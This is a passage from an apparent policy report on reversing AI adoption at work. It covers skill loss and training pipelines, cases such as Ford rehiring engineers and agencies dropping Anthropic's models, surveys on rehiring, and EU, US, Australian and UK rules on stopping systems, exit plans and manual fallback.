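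Huang and Vishnoi describe their model as a guide to general patterns and did not fit it to data on real workers. They assume that everyone working without AI eventually becomes perfect, which strongly favours human work because people working alone then always overtake an imperfect AI. Real clerks may never become as accurate as good software, in which case depending on it could bring a lasting improvement in results.

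In the model, people stay dependent because they keep choosing the AI, which by then does the work better than they do. If the office switched it off, any clerk with some skill left would begin to improve. Both models therefore support a warning about how people drift into dependence more than a claim that they can never get out of it.

### When nobody trains successors

Losing the junior jobs in which people learn can be much more serious than skill erosion in individuals. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the early 1980s were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Such a plant might work well for 20 years and then run into trouble when its first operators retire.

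Testing the existing staff would not reveal this problem. Suppose a region has 100 experienced benefits clerks who never forget anything, but 8% leave each year and no office trains replacements. The clerks who remain would all pass a test, but there would be only 43 of them after ten years and 19 after 20 years.

The shortage also slows recovery, because experienced clerks have to teach the new ones. Suppose each can train one person at a time, training takes two years, and new clerks can teach others once they are trained. If 8% of experienced clerks still leave each year, the region would need about four years to get from 43 clerks back to 100, and about six years from 19. If no experienced clerks were left, the region would have to start with manuals and retired staff.

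This gives the H in Park and colleagues' equation a more convincing meaning. Someone who has forgotten a skill can take a course, but a profession with few experts left has few people to teach the skill. The ε then stands for whatever survives without those experts, such as textbooks, training programmes and old records.

Rehiring former staff can help while they are still available and remember the work, but not if the people the office needs were never trained. For example, the accountant who began fixed-asset work with the software already in place had to learn the task for the first time after the firm stopped using the software.

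An experiment with school students, cited by Heydari and by Park and colleagues, shows how AI can interfere with learning. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary version of the language model GPT-4 did better while they had it, but later scored 17% lower on exams without it than students who had never used it. A tutoring version that gave hints based on teachers' advice largely avoided the harm. The experiment lasted only a few sessions and involved beginners at school, so it is weak evidence about junior clerks. But it suggests organisations could use AI in training without losing the skill, if they design the tool for learning.

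Organisations may also be able to use simulations and past cases to train people for jobs that AI has taken over. Pilots practise emergencies in simulators, and a benefits office could have trainees decide old claims and compare their answers with the correct ones. This would teach them the rules and the common mistakes, but they would learn less about talking to an applicant who has just lost a job unless they also handled some real claims.

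There is little direct evidence on how much expertise institutions lose this way. The companies Anthropic interviewed had mostly kept their current experts, so the effect may take years to appear. Canada's pay centre in Miramichi shows that work can slow for lack of experienced people even if nobody forgets anything.

### When losing a skill is harmless

People have always given up skills when better tools arrived, and keeping every old skill would waste time they could spend learning new ones. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the examples of typing, which replaced cursive, and automatic gearboxes, which spared drivers from changing gear. They see a problem when the lost skill is still valuable, especially when people remain responsible for work they no longer understand.

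Losing a skill is harmless if nobody will need it to do the work, check it or learn something else. Few clerks need to multiply large numbers by hand, because calculators are cheap, easy to replace and simple to check against each other. But a clerk who can't estimate a reasonable answer may not notice that somebody typed an extra zero. An office can give up long multiplication and still require staff to recognise a monthly award that is ten times too large.

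Losing a skill may also be sensible if other people keep it. The accounting firm could have left fixed-asset work to its software supplier and paid for advice when needed, as many companies do with legal work. It would have needed a supplier that was likely to stay in business, a contract that guaranteed help, and an employee who knew enough to ask the right questions. If all of a supplier's customers give up the skill, they may all need its experts at once.

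The benefits of automation also matter. Heydari cites a trial of breast-cancer screening in which AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44.3% while finding a similar number of cancers. A later analysis found that the AI-supported process detected a larger share of cancers. If that continues, patients could be better off even if radiologists slowly get worse at reading scans without AI. The harm from that loss of skill would depend on how often the AI fails, whether radiologists can still spot its mistakes, and how long patients can safely wait when the AI is unavailable.

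The claims office can apply the same reasoning to each skill. It can stop teaching clerks to look up entitlements in a printed table if it has a second calculator that works without the AI. It has a much weaker case for letting them forget which rents are implausible, because the office would need that knowledge to check the AI and to work without it, and neither the calculator nor the tax records can replace it.

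## What have reversals of AI adoption cost?

Some employers have already had to pay to regain skills they had given up. In the best-known case, the carmaker Ford announced in June 2026 that over three years it had hired or promoted about 350 experienced engineers after automated quality systems fell short. Other cases include a bank that cancelled redundancies within weeks and government agencies that were ordered to change AI supplier.

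### What Ford had automated

Ford used AI in at least two kinds of quality work. Cameras on the assembly line check details such as hose and electrical connections, and alert a worker when something looks wrong. Ford's chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, told investors in October 2025 that the company was installing 900 AI-powered cameras, according to a BBC report reposted on the website of SCSC, a British club for safety engineers.

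The other use was in design. Charles Poon, who runs hardware engineering at Ford, said the company had mistakenly expected that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce good products. TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short* quotes Poon as saying that Ford had paid too little attention to its most knowledgeable engineers, and that such people needed to train the tools. A written requirement can specify how a tailgate should close, but it may leave out what an engineer learned from earlier tailgates that didn't close properly.

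Many of those engineers had left before Ford could use their knowledge (Quartz, 2026), but AI doesn't seem to have been the main reason. Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026) traces the shortage to a 2019 restructuring meant to make Ford more agile and flatten its management. Ford is therefore a poor example of a company rehiring people it had replaced with AI, because it lost their experience for other reasons and then relied on automation that needed it.

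### What the engineers do now

Ford (2026) describes the engineers as internal auditors. They have no daily production work and run compulsory weekly reviews to look for possible failures before a design reaches the factory. They also train younger colleagues and reprogram the AI tools. During tests of a new option for the Explorer, a team that included one of these engineers, Samuel Matt, found that part of the manual tailgate closure didn't work.

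Ford's own article puts the number of engineers at roughly 300, while a spokesperson told Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, that there were more than 350. Only some of them were returning to Ford, because the group also includes people from suppliers and other carmakers, and staff whom Ford promoted.

Ford kept its automated tools and added cameras while it was adding engineers. By June 2026 it had more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants. Ford's restoration was partial, because people regained a role in checking designs while software continued to monitor the assembly line.

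The OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures* (2026), an entry in a database of AI-related harm, classifies the case as an AI incident on the grounds that AI-driven design and production led to defects. Ford's statements more clearly support the weaker claim that automated checks failed to prevent defects.

### What Ford lost and saved

Ford has published figures on defects but not on what the engineers cost. If each cost $200,000 a year, including benefits, 350 engineers would cost $70 million a year. Rogelberg reports that recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, so preventing about 1.5% of that would cover the cost of the engineers. Jim Farley, the chief executive, says falling warranty and recall costs are already saving Ford hundreds of millions of dollars.

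This fits the view that institutions reverse AI adoption when doing so is profitable. But even with losses this large, Ford needed about three years to assemble the group, and it is still paying for earlier mistakes. In June 2026 it remained the most recalled carmaker in America and expected about $1 billion in warranty and materials costs that year. Galhotra expected recalls to fall as newer vehicles replaced older ones but couldn't say when.

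It is hard to know how much the engineers contributed to Ford's rise from tenth to first among mainstream brands in a JD Power survey that counts problems in the first 90 days of ownership. Over the previous few years, Ford had also replaced about two-thirds of its senior leaders in engineering, supply and manufacturing, brought suppliers into the design process earlier, and tested its software more thoroughly. Its largest improvement was in infotainment, and Ford credits that improvement to software. Quality also improved across the industry that year, according to JD Power (2026).

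### Three smaller reversals

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its job cuts before it had lost the staff it needed. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The bank said the system had reduced the number of calls, but the Finance Sector Union said calls were rising and managers were offering overtime. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant, and let the staff keep them. It continued to pursue AI, announcing a partnership with OpenAI the same month.

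Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. It began recruiting people again in 2025, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that it had relied too much on automation to cut costs. A spokesperson told Hong (2026, *‘AI rebounding’*) that Klarna was directly hiring only a "small number" of highly skilled people, and that it needed human agents for complex and sensitive cases. Klarna has returned some of the work to people but still leaves routine enquiries largely to AI.

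McDonald's came closer to simply stopping. It had tested IBM software that took drive-through orders at more than 100 restaurants, and in June 2024 it told its American restaurants to switch the software off by late July. Staff were still taking orders at the counter and could take them at the drive-through too, so McDonald's didn't have to rebuild a workforce. The company said it still expected to use voice ordering in future.

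### How common is rehiring?

SHL, which sells employee assessments, published a survey in October 2026. The research firm Propeller Insights questioned 2,036 employed adults online in June and July, about half in the United States and half in Britain. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) reports that 19% of the Americans and 13% of the British said an employer had laid them off or replaced them because of AI and later asked them back. The American figure is a share of all American respondents, although the headline of Hong's article presents it as a share of workers whom AI had replaced.

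Taken literally, the American figure is implausible. The United States has about 160 million workers, so 19.1% would mean that employers had replaced and then invited back some 30 million people. Hong also cites Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements, which counted about 176,000 planned job cuts that employers attributed to AI between January 2025 and October 2026. Employers don't announce every cut, but that can hardly explain a more than 150-fold difference.

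Gallup's results raise the same doubt. In February 2026, Gallup surveyed 23,717 employed Americans and asked those who had been laid off to explain why in their own words. Only 1% gave AI or automation as the main reason, according to 4 Corner Resources, a staffing company. This figure may be too low, because workers don't always know why they lost a job. SHL's survey may have overstated replacement, because some people may have counted a change of duties as being replaced, and others may have answered carelessly. It also recorded how many people were invited to return, but not how many accepted.

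Surveys of employers ask a different question: how many of the organisations that cut jobs because of AI later filled them again?

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Half, July 2026 | American hiring managers whose organisations had cut jobs because of AI | 32% had reinstated the same or similar jobs |
| Careerminds, February 2026 | Human resources leaders whose organisations had made layoffs because of AI | 68% had refilled at least a quarter of the jobs |
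| Gartner, October 2025 | 321 leaders of customer service departments | 20% had reduced staff while adopting AI |

The first two results differ by a factor of two, and the wording may explain some of that. Innovative Human Capital explains that Careerminds contacted 600 human resources leaders who had all made layoffs in the past year. People Matters reports the results for those who had cut jobs because of AI. An organisation that regularly hires and fires would be likely to appear in this sample, and might have refilled many of the jobs anyway.

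Gartner found that only about 64 of 321 departments had cut staff at all, according to TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026). Even if most of those 64 rehired, they would be a small part of the whole group.

Refilling a job doesn't always mean AI failed. In the Robert Half survey, 40% of the managers who had reinstated jobs said the work needed knowledge of the organisation or context that AI couldn't replace, and 38% said it needed more human oversight than they had expected. But 39% mentioned growing demand. A company whose AI works well may attract more customers and need more people to serve them.

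Each of these firms would also benefit if employers believed they had cut jobs too hastily, though this doesn't make the firms' results wrong. SHL sells assessments, Robert Half supplies staff, Careerminds sells workforce-planning software, and Gartner sells advice.

### What returning workers ask for

SHL's survey suggests what terms replaced workers would want before returning. Of those who said an employer had asked them back, 51% wanted a substantial pay rise, 42% wanted written guarantees of job security, and 40% wanted to know how the employer would use AI in their job. Among the Americans, 30% wanted an apology or an acknowledgement from the company's leaders. Only 8% of the replaced workers would have refused to return on any terms. These percentages describe about 330 people, who may accept different terms when they need work.

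A pay rise adds to costs for years. Suppose the claims office once paid its clerks £30,000 and has to offer £33,000 to fill the 37 empty posts. It would pay £111,000 more every year, on top of recruitment and training, and the clerks who never left would probably expect the same rise. Guaranteeing job security would give the office less freedom to cut staff if better software arrived.

Gartner predicts that by 2029 employers will need to rehire 30% of the people they laid off because of AI, and it expects rehiring to cost more than the original jobs did. The research firm Forrester instead predicts that employers will quietly reverse half of these layoffs by hiring abroad or at lower pay, according to *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026). Both forecasts could come true for different jobs.

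If Forrester is right, an employer could save money on a reversal while its former staff bear much of the cost. The employer would also recover less of what it had lost. For example, a new clerk in another country could apply the benefit rules for lower pay but wouldn't know about the warehouse's payslips.

### When the government ordered a change of supplier

All these employers chose to go back, but in February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security.

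The president told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately but gave the Pentagon and some others six months. An internal Pentagon memo in March set a 180-day limit for removing the products from Pentagon systems. It allowed exemptions only for critical work that directly supported national security and had no workable alternative. Units that wanted an exemption had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Contractors also had to stop using the products in their work for the Pentagon.

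Within days, the State Department switched its internal chatbot from Claude to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that was then almost a year old. Staff could keep using the same chatbot, but with an older model.

The change was harder for the military. Reuters reported in March that Pentagon staff and contractors were reluctant to give up tools they considered better than the alternatives. Replacement systems needed new security approvals, which could take months, and some staff had gone back to spreadsheets for analysis that Claude had been doing. Palantir, a contractor whose Maven software helps the military analyse intelligence and choose targets, had built some of its workflows with Claude and would have to rebuild them.

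Anthropic challenged the government in court. A federal judge in California blocked much of the order in March, but the Pentagon's designation under a separate law remained in force in November. The deadline is only the time officials allowed, so it can't be used to measure how long the work took or what it cost.

The agencies could replace the AI with other companies' AI, so this case provides little evidence about whether they could have returned the work to people. Rival suppliers were eager for the contracts, as the economists who doubt lasting lock-in would expect, but the agencies still had to do the work of switching.

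### Organisations that stay silent

Public reports of reversals make going back look easier than it is. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by its successful members. A company that rehires engineers and then tops a quality survey has good reason to publicize it, but one that regrets its redesign and can't afford to undo it has little reason to say so, since an announcement would worry its customers and investors.

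Suppose 100 companies regret replacing staff with AI. Thirty publicly rehire, 20 quietly hire people under new job titles, and 50 can't afford to go back. Newspaper readers would hear about the 30 public reversals but not about the companies that were stuck. A confidential survey might also find the 20 that rehired quietly, but if its questions covered only rehiring, it wouldn't distinguish the 50 that were stuck from companies that were happy with their AI.

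It is hard to know how common reversals are, as Bussewitz (2026) concludes in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*. Quiet rehiring makes reversals look rarer than they are. News coverage can have the opposite effect and exaggerate how often AI fails, since a company that replaced 50 people without trouble attracts less interest than one that had to ask them back.

Forrester found that 55% of employers regretted cutting jobs because of AI, while 32% of those in Robert Half's survey had reinstated jobs. The difference does not measure the share of employers that want to reverse their cuts but can't, because the two firms asked different employers different questions. An employer may also regret the bad publicity and still prefer the new system. A better survey would ask employers that had not rehired whether they would restore the old jobs if doing so cost nothing,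 then ask those that said yes what was stopping them.

Public bodies are easier to study than private companies because auditors can publish reports on their failures. Canadians know how difficult it has been to leave the Phoenix pay system largely because the Auditor General investigated it. A private company with a similar problem might never have to disclose it.

### What made it easier to go back

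The table compares how the organisations changed course and who was available to do the work.

| Organisation | Type of reversal | Time | Who did the work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank | Cancelled the job cuts | About a month | The same staff |
| McDonald's | Stopped a test | Several weeks | Staff already in the restaurants |
| Klarna | Partly restored human work | Began in 2025 | Some new recruits, with AI still in use |
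| Ford | Partly restored human work | About three years | Former staff, outside recruits and promoted staff, with AI still in use |
| State Department | Replaced the model in its chatbot | Days | Another company's model |
| Pentagon | Ordered the removal of one supplier | 180 days allowed | Other models, and staff with spreadsheets |

The organisations that still had their staff reversed AI adoption fastest. Time since adoption seems to matter less in itself, since McDonald's had been testing its software for about three years and could still stop within weeks. Delay makes reversal harder when staff leave in the meantime. If Commonwealth Bank had waited a year, some of the 45 employees would have taken other jobs, and the bank would have had to recruit and train replacements.

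Ford started rebuilding its expertise about four years after the 2019 cuts, and it could do so partly because other companies had kept people with similar skills. Engineers who leave one carmaker often go to another or to a supplier. The claims office could do the same only while neighbouring offices still employed clerks.

Reversal is harder when more systems are connected to the AI, even if no staff have left. The State Department could change the model behind one chatbot in days, while the Pentagon had to find every place where it or a contractor used Claude, and some of those uses needed new approval. The Finnish accounting firm that dropped its specialised software had a related problem, because nobody there knew everything the software had been doing.

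Six cases are too few to show how much each of these factors contributes, especially as large organisations tend to have more connected systems and these six had very different reasons for changing course. But the claims office could measure two of the factors. It could list every system that relies on its language model, and once a year ask its 37 former clerks whether they would come back and for how much. If only five say yes, the office knows it would have to train most of its replacements, and can work out the cost before it needs them.

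## What do existing rules require about stopping, exit and fallback?

Many rules on reversing AI cover stopping a system, and some cover replacing a supplier in detail, but very few mention returning the work to people, and those that do are mostly voluntary. For example, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to register every contract for the outside computer services they rely on and mark those that support critical functions. This register is much like the list the claims office could make, but DORA doesn't require banks to find out whether former staff would come back.

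### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, to design the system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, and "disregard, override or reverse" what it produces. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a button or something similar.

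Overriding an output corrects one decision. A reviewer in the claims office could correct the award of the applicant who entered the weekly rent this way, but only if the claim reached the reviewer.

A "safe state" is easier to define for a machine than for an office. A factory robot is usually safe once it stops moving. If the claims office stops its system, undecided claims pile up, and Article 14 doesn't require anyone to be available to decide them. Article 15 mentions backup plans, but only as one possible way to make a system technically robust, and a second copy of the software could serve as the backup.

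The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. The duty to suspend use doesn't cover what happens to the work afterwards.

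The Act lets deployers organise their own staff, so it sets no maximum caseload. An office that expected each reviewer to approve 90 claims a day would struggle to show that it gave them enough support, but a regulator or court would have to decide each case.

Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. The claims office took a year to review the school cook's award. If it had kept its logs for only six months, it would have deleted the original calculation before anyone looked for the mistake.

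Article 27 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a fallback. Before using most high-risk systems, public bodies must assess the effects on people's rights and describe what they will do if the risks materialise. A benefits office could include a plan for deciding claims by hand, but the Act doesn't require one.

### Later deadlines and older systems

None of these duties applies yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), written by the law firm CMS with Microsoft as its promoter, says the duties were postponed because technical standards were not ready and some countries had not yet appointed the bodies that assess AI systems.

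The Act will cover systems already in use when the duties begin only if their design later changes significantly. According to CMS, a supplier that has put a single unit on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Redesigning an old system, for example to make it easier to oversee, could therefore bring it under the Act.

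For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A benefits office that installed its system in November 2027 and did not change the design would have 33 months to comply, but it could dismiss its clerks within six months. The clerks, who are the people best qualified to oversee the system, might have been gone for two years by the time the law required competent overseers.

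The European Union also weakened a duty on every organisation using AI. These organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge. Even the original duty concerned knowledge of AI, so it would not have required a reviewer to know which rents are implausible.

### What a bank has to be able to leave

Financial firms already have stricter duties under DORA. They need an exit plan for every outside computer service that supports a critical or important function. The plan sets out how to leave the supplier or system without interrupting the service. A language model that a bank rents to assess loans would normally need one.

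The European Union requires these firms to prepare for a supplier that fails, delivers worse service or loses the contract. They must be able to leave a supplier without disrupting their business, breaking regulations or harming customers. They must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house. Their contracts must include a transition period in which the old supplier keeps providing the service.

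A right to cancel is therefore not enough. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* reports a warning from the company Copla that a bank may have the right to terminate a contract but be unable to leave the provider in practice. Wuttke and colleagues made a similar argument about ministries.

DORA requires firms to test their exit plans "sufficiently" and review them periodically, in proportion to their size and risk, but it doesn't define "sufficiently". Firms must also test their plans for continuing through a disruption. The detailed rule, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 25 Testing of the ICT business continuity plans* (2024), requires these tests to assess whether a firm can keep its critical functions going.

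DORA does not require a human fallback in general, but it can lead to one in a particular case. Suppose a bank uses a supplier's model to decide mortgage applications. Its exit plan could rely on a second supplier's model, a model on the bank's own servers, or 30 loan officers, and DORA allows any of these that works. The second supplier would probably be cheapest, and the bank could then pass its test without employing anyone who can judge a mortgage application. But if no other model were good enough, only the loan officers would work, and a supervisor could reasonably ask whether the bank still had them.

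The duty to plan an exit also covers only arrangements with outside suppliers, so a bank that builds and runs its own model doesn't need an exit plan for that model. It still has to test whether it can keep operating when the model fails, but it could meet that test with a spare system.

### Kill switches in the Financial Stability Board's proposals

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, consulted in 2026 on 12 non-binding "sound practices" for adopting AI, from which firms can choose. For AI agents, the practices include lists of prohibited actions, points where a person must approve the next step, audit trails and kill switches. These controls limit or stop an agent but don't prepare anyone to take over its work.

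Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation* objects that the practices describe controls without explaining how a firm or its supervisor could check that they work. None of the board's case studies shows anybody using a kill switch, even in a test. The company promotes its own framework for checking AI controls, so it stands to gain from this criticism, but Phoenix also had an untested contingency plan. Certavixx wants regulators to treat an untested emergency stop as a failing that other strengths cannot offset.

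Certavixx also points to a gap in American rules. Banks there have long followed official guidance on managing the risks of their statistical models, but the version regulators issued in 2026 leaves out generative AI and AI agents.

### Changing supplier under the Data Act

Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given customers in every industry a right to switch cloud suppliers. It should cover most AI models that a supplier runs on its own servers.

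Suppose a claims office in an EU country gives its supplier notice on 1 March that it is switching. The supplier can require at most two months' notice and then normally has 30 days to complete the move, so the office should be out by the end of May. If the supplier shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible, it can take up to seven months instead, until 1 December. The supplier must keep the service running throughout the move, and from 12 January 2027 it may not charge for the switch.

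The office can take its data to another supplier or to its own computers. But the supplier may hold back its trade secrets, so the office can't take the model and has to find another that reads payslips equally well. The deadlines bind only the old supplier, so the right to leave in three months is little help if the office needs a year to test the new system.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter switching rules for many customised services under older contracts. Customers may find these services the hardest to leave, because no rival sells software that a supplier has adapted to one office.

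### Decisions that a person must make

The EU's Platform Work Directive protects people who find work through apps, such as taxi drivers and couriers. Unlike the rules on exit, it keeps certain decisions with people from the start. Only a person may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can ask for a review of that decision, and the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. The platform must also employ enough people to oversee its automated systems, give them authority to overrule the software, and protect them from dismissal for doing so.

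The platform must also evaluate how its automated decisions affect workers at least every two years. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, it must take steps to prevent this, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it.

A platform that follows these rules will always have somebody with recent experience of deciding whether to close an account. This avoids the problem the Finnish accountants had, when they had to relearn a task years after handing it over. But the rules cover only a few of the decisions a platform makes, and software can still assign jobs and set pay.

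Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a driver generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, so for now the protection depends on which country the driver works in.

### Rules for government agencies

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued two memoranda that set AI rules for US federal agencies. The one on using AI covers "high-impact" systems, such as those that decide access to benefits. Agencies must test and monitor these systems, train the people who operate them, and give affected people a way to appeal. Where feasible, the system must also have a fail-safe that limits serious harm. Since April 2026, agencies have had to stop using high-impact systems that don't meet these requirements.

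An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously obstruct critical operations. This is sensible when stopping a system would endanger people, but it also gives the agencies most dependent on AI the best case for an exemption. The Pentagon's order to remove Anthropic's products contained a similar exemption.

The memorandum on purchasing requires agencies to guard against lock-in when they write contracts, for instance by asking for portable data and help transferring knowledge. An executive order of July 2025 requires the supplier to pay for decommissioning a language model if an agency cancels the contract because the model breaks the administration's rules on political neutrality. Few other rules on AI specify who pays for leaving.

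NIST, the American standards institute, publishes voluntary guidance. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) calls for organisations to have ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that doesn't perform as intended, and to make somebody responsible for them. Its later guidance on generative AI, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *GV-6.2-006*, calls for policies to test fallback arrangements, which may include manual processing. It's one of the few official texts to mention returning to manual work, but it leaves organisations free to choose another fallback.

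Australia's technical standard for AI in government has 148 criteria, each marked as required or recommended. It requires agencies to consider alternatives that don't use AI, introduce systems in phases, test whether people can control them, and plan for disruptions. Agencies must also have a plan for retiring a system, including an analysis of what its removal would affect. The standard recommends, but does not require, a way to undo a failed update by returning to the last stable version of the same system. None of the criteria requires or recommends having staff who could do the work without the system.

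### Manual processing as an option in Britain

The ICO, which enforces data protection law in Britain, comes closest to describing a return to human work. Its *Human review* separates ways to meet its expectations from options to consider. The expectations include a manageable caseload and proper training for reviewers, and a log of which decisions they override and why.

The ICO's options include a fallback for when reviewers find a problem that casts doubt on the system's competence. The organisation could agree in advance how long to use the fallback while developers fix the AI, and could move to a hybrid or fully manual process if the service failed. The ICO seems to have a temporary outage in mind. A British claims office could meet all the listed expectations and still be unable to decide one week's claims by hand.

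### How the duties compare

The table sorts these duties by the three levels of reversal.

| Instrument | Who has to comply | Main duty | Level of reversal | Proof required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Build in ways to override and stop the system | Stopping | Technical documents and an assessment before sale |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations using those systems, from the same dates | Appoint competent overseers and suspend a dangerous system | Stopping | Logs, kept for at least six months |
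| DORA | Financial firms | Be able to leave suppliers of critical services | Replacing, or restoring if the firm chooses | Written and tested exit plans |
| Financial Stability Board practices | Nobody (voluntary) | Limit agents and be able to shut them off | Stopping | None |
| Data Act | Cloud suppliers | Let customers leave by set deadlines | Replacing | Contract terms |
| Platform Work Directive | Work platforms, through national law | Have a person decide on account closures | Keeps some decisions with people | Written reasons and regular evaluations |
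| US memoranda | Federal agencies | Stop non-compliant systems and avoid lock-in | Stopping and replacing | Test results, impact assessments and recorded waivers |
| NIST guidance | Nobody (voluntary) | Be able to deactivate systems and test a fallback | Stopping, possibly restoring | None |
| Australian standard | Government agencies | Plan for disruptions and retirement | Stopping | Written plans and records |
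| ICO advice on fallback | Nobody (optional) | Consider a manual process | Restoring | None |

None of the binding rules in the table requires an institution to show that it can restore the work without AI. DORA comes closest because it requires firms to prove that an important service can survive the loss of a supplier, but firms can meet that requirement by using other software.

Rights to human review preserve a little of the ability to restore a service run by people. Data protection law in both the EU and Britain lets people ask for human intervention when a machine alone has made a decision that significantly affects them, so an office needs somebody who can reconsider a case. Suppose 2% of the claims office's 800 weekly applicants, or 16 people, ask for this. The office could meet its obligation to them with one clerk working at the old pace, but it would need 39 more to restore the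 service.

The clerk's claims would also be unusual, because they would come from people confident enough to complain. Handling them is useful experience, but it wouldn't teach the clerk much about applicants who don't know they are underpaid.

### What supervisors have found

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet, so nobody can measure compliance with them. The best evidence comes from finance and covers outsourced services of all kinds, not just AI.

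BaFin, the German financial regulator, found that a year after DORA took effect, many contracts with computer suppliers still had no exit plan, and firms had not updated a large number to include the terms the law requires (Schmeisser 2026, *The First Year of DORA*). Schmeisser reported these findings for Fabasoft, which sells DORA compliance software. The findings don't show how many of the missing plans concerned critical services, for which DORA requires an exit plan.

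ECB Banking Supervision (2025) classed 9.9% of the critical functions that large euro-area banks had outsourced as non-compliant, down two percentage points from a year earlier. The figure is from the end of 2023, before DORA applied, and doesn't separate missing exit plans from other faults.

Other figures, from the ECB, suggest how hard an exit would be. According to Finextra's *ECB warns banks on outsourcing risks*, banks could not take back in-house about 20% of their external contracts for critical functions if something went wrong, and could not replace the supplier for about 5%. About half the contracts covered time-critical work. "In-house" here includes running the same software on the bank's own computers, so the share that banks could return to people working without that software may well be smaller than the share they could take in-house.

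Arthur Cox's *A Practitioner's Guide to IT Outsourcing* gives much higher figures than the ECB. About 82% of critical or important arrangements were difficult or impossible to substitute, and 95% of those were also difficult or impossible to bring back in-house. Together, these figures imply that about 78% of all such arrangements were difficult or impossible both to substitute and to bring back. Much of the difference from the ECB's figures is probably because these include difficult exits, which a bank may manage with enough time and money.

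If a bank reports that it can neither replace a supplier nor take the work back, the exit plan it is required to write for that supplier describes something the bank doesn't believe it can do. The plan may still be worth writing, because it could persuade managers to develop an alternative. But a supervisor who checks only whether the plan exists would not find out that the bank thinks it is unworkable.

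Financial institutions' testing appears to be weak. KPMG's *DORA implementation in practice*, a 2026 survey, found that they had set up formal testing programmes but did not test intensively or often enough to meet the requirements. It also found that firms were under considerable pressure to improve their exit strategies. KPMG sells advice on both testing and exit strategies. ECB Banking Supervision has separately told banks to do more to fix known weaknesses in their arrangements with outside suppliers.

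These figures mostly count documents and banks' own estimates. None of them shows how long a bank took to leave a supplier in a test, how many errors it made in the process, or whether its staff could have done any of the work themselves.

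## What would a full reversibility requirement contain and cost?

An inspector can time a return to human work only if the institution has kept the means to do that work. A full requirement would therefore have to start before the redesign, when managers know least about the damage it might do. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. Croy repeats Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908 people could easily have changed how they built and used cars, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol.

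Collingridge did not expect prediction to improve, and advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little harm and costs little to fix. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that the option with low fixed costs is safer when nobody knows what a remedy would cost. They add that a system of many small units gives more options for reversing a decision than one with a few large units, though it gives up economies of scale. An agency with 30 claims offices could redesign three of them and keep clerks in the other 27 until it saw the results. Canada instead moved pay work for 46 departments to one centre.

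Croy objects that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and that early on nobody can say how much to spend on it. The mistakes may turn out to be rare or trivial. Accepting less flexibility can also be reasonable when a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS. But Croy also thinks Collingridge exaggerated people's ignorance of a new technology's effects. The effects of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. Redesigning a claims office around AI is more like the electric car, because experience with enterprise software has already shown several ways such projects go wrong, though not how often.

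### What an open choice is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, gave economists a way to value keeping a choice open. They considered an owner who can preserve or develop land. The owner can develop preserved land later but can't restore developed land, and will know more about the benefits of each choice after waiting.

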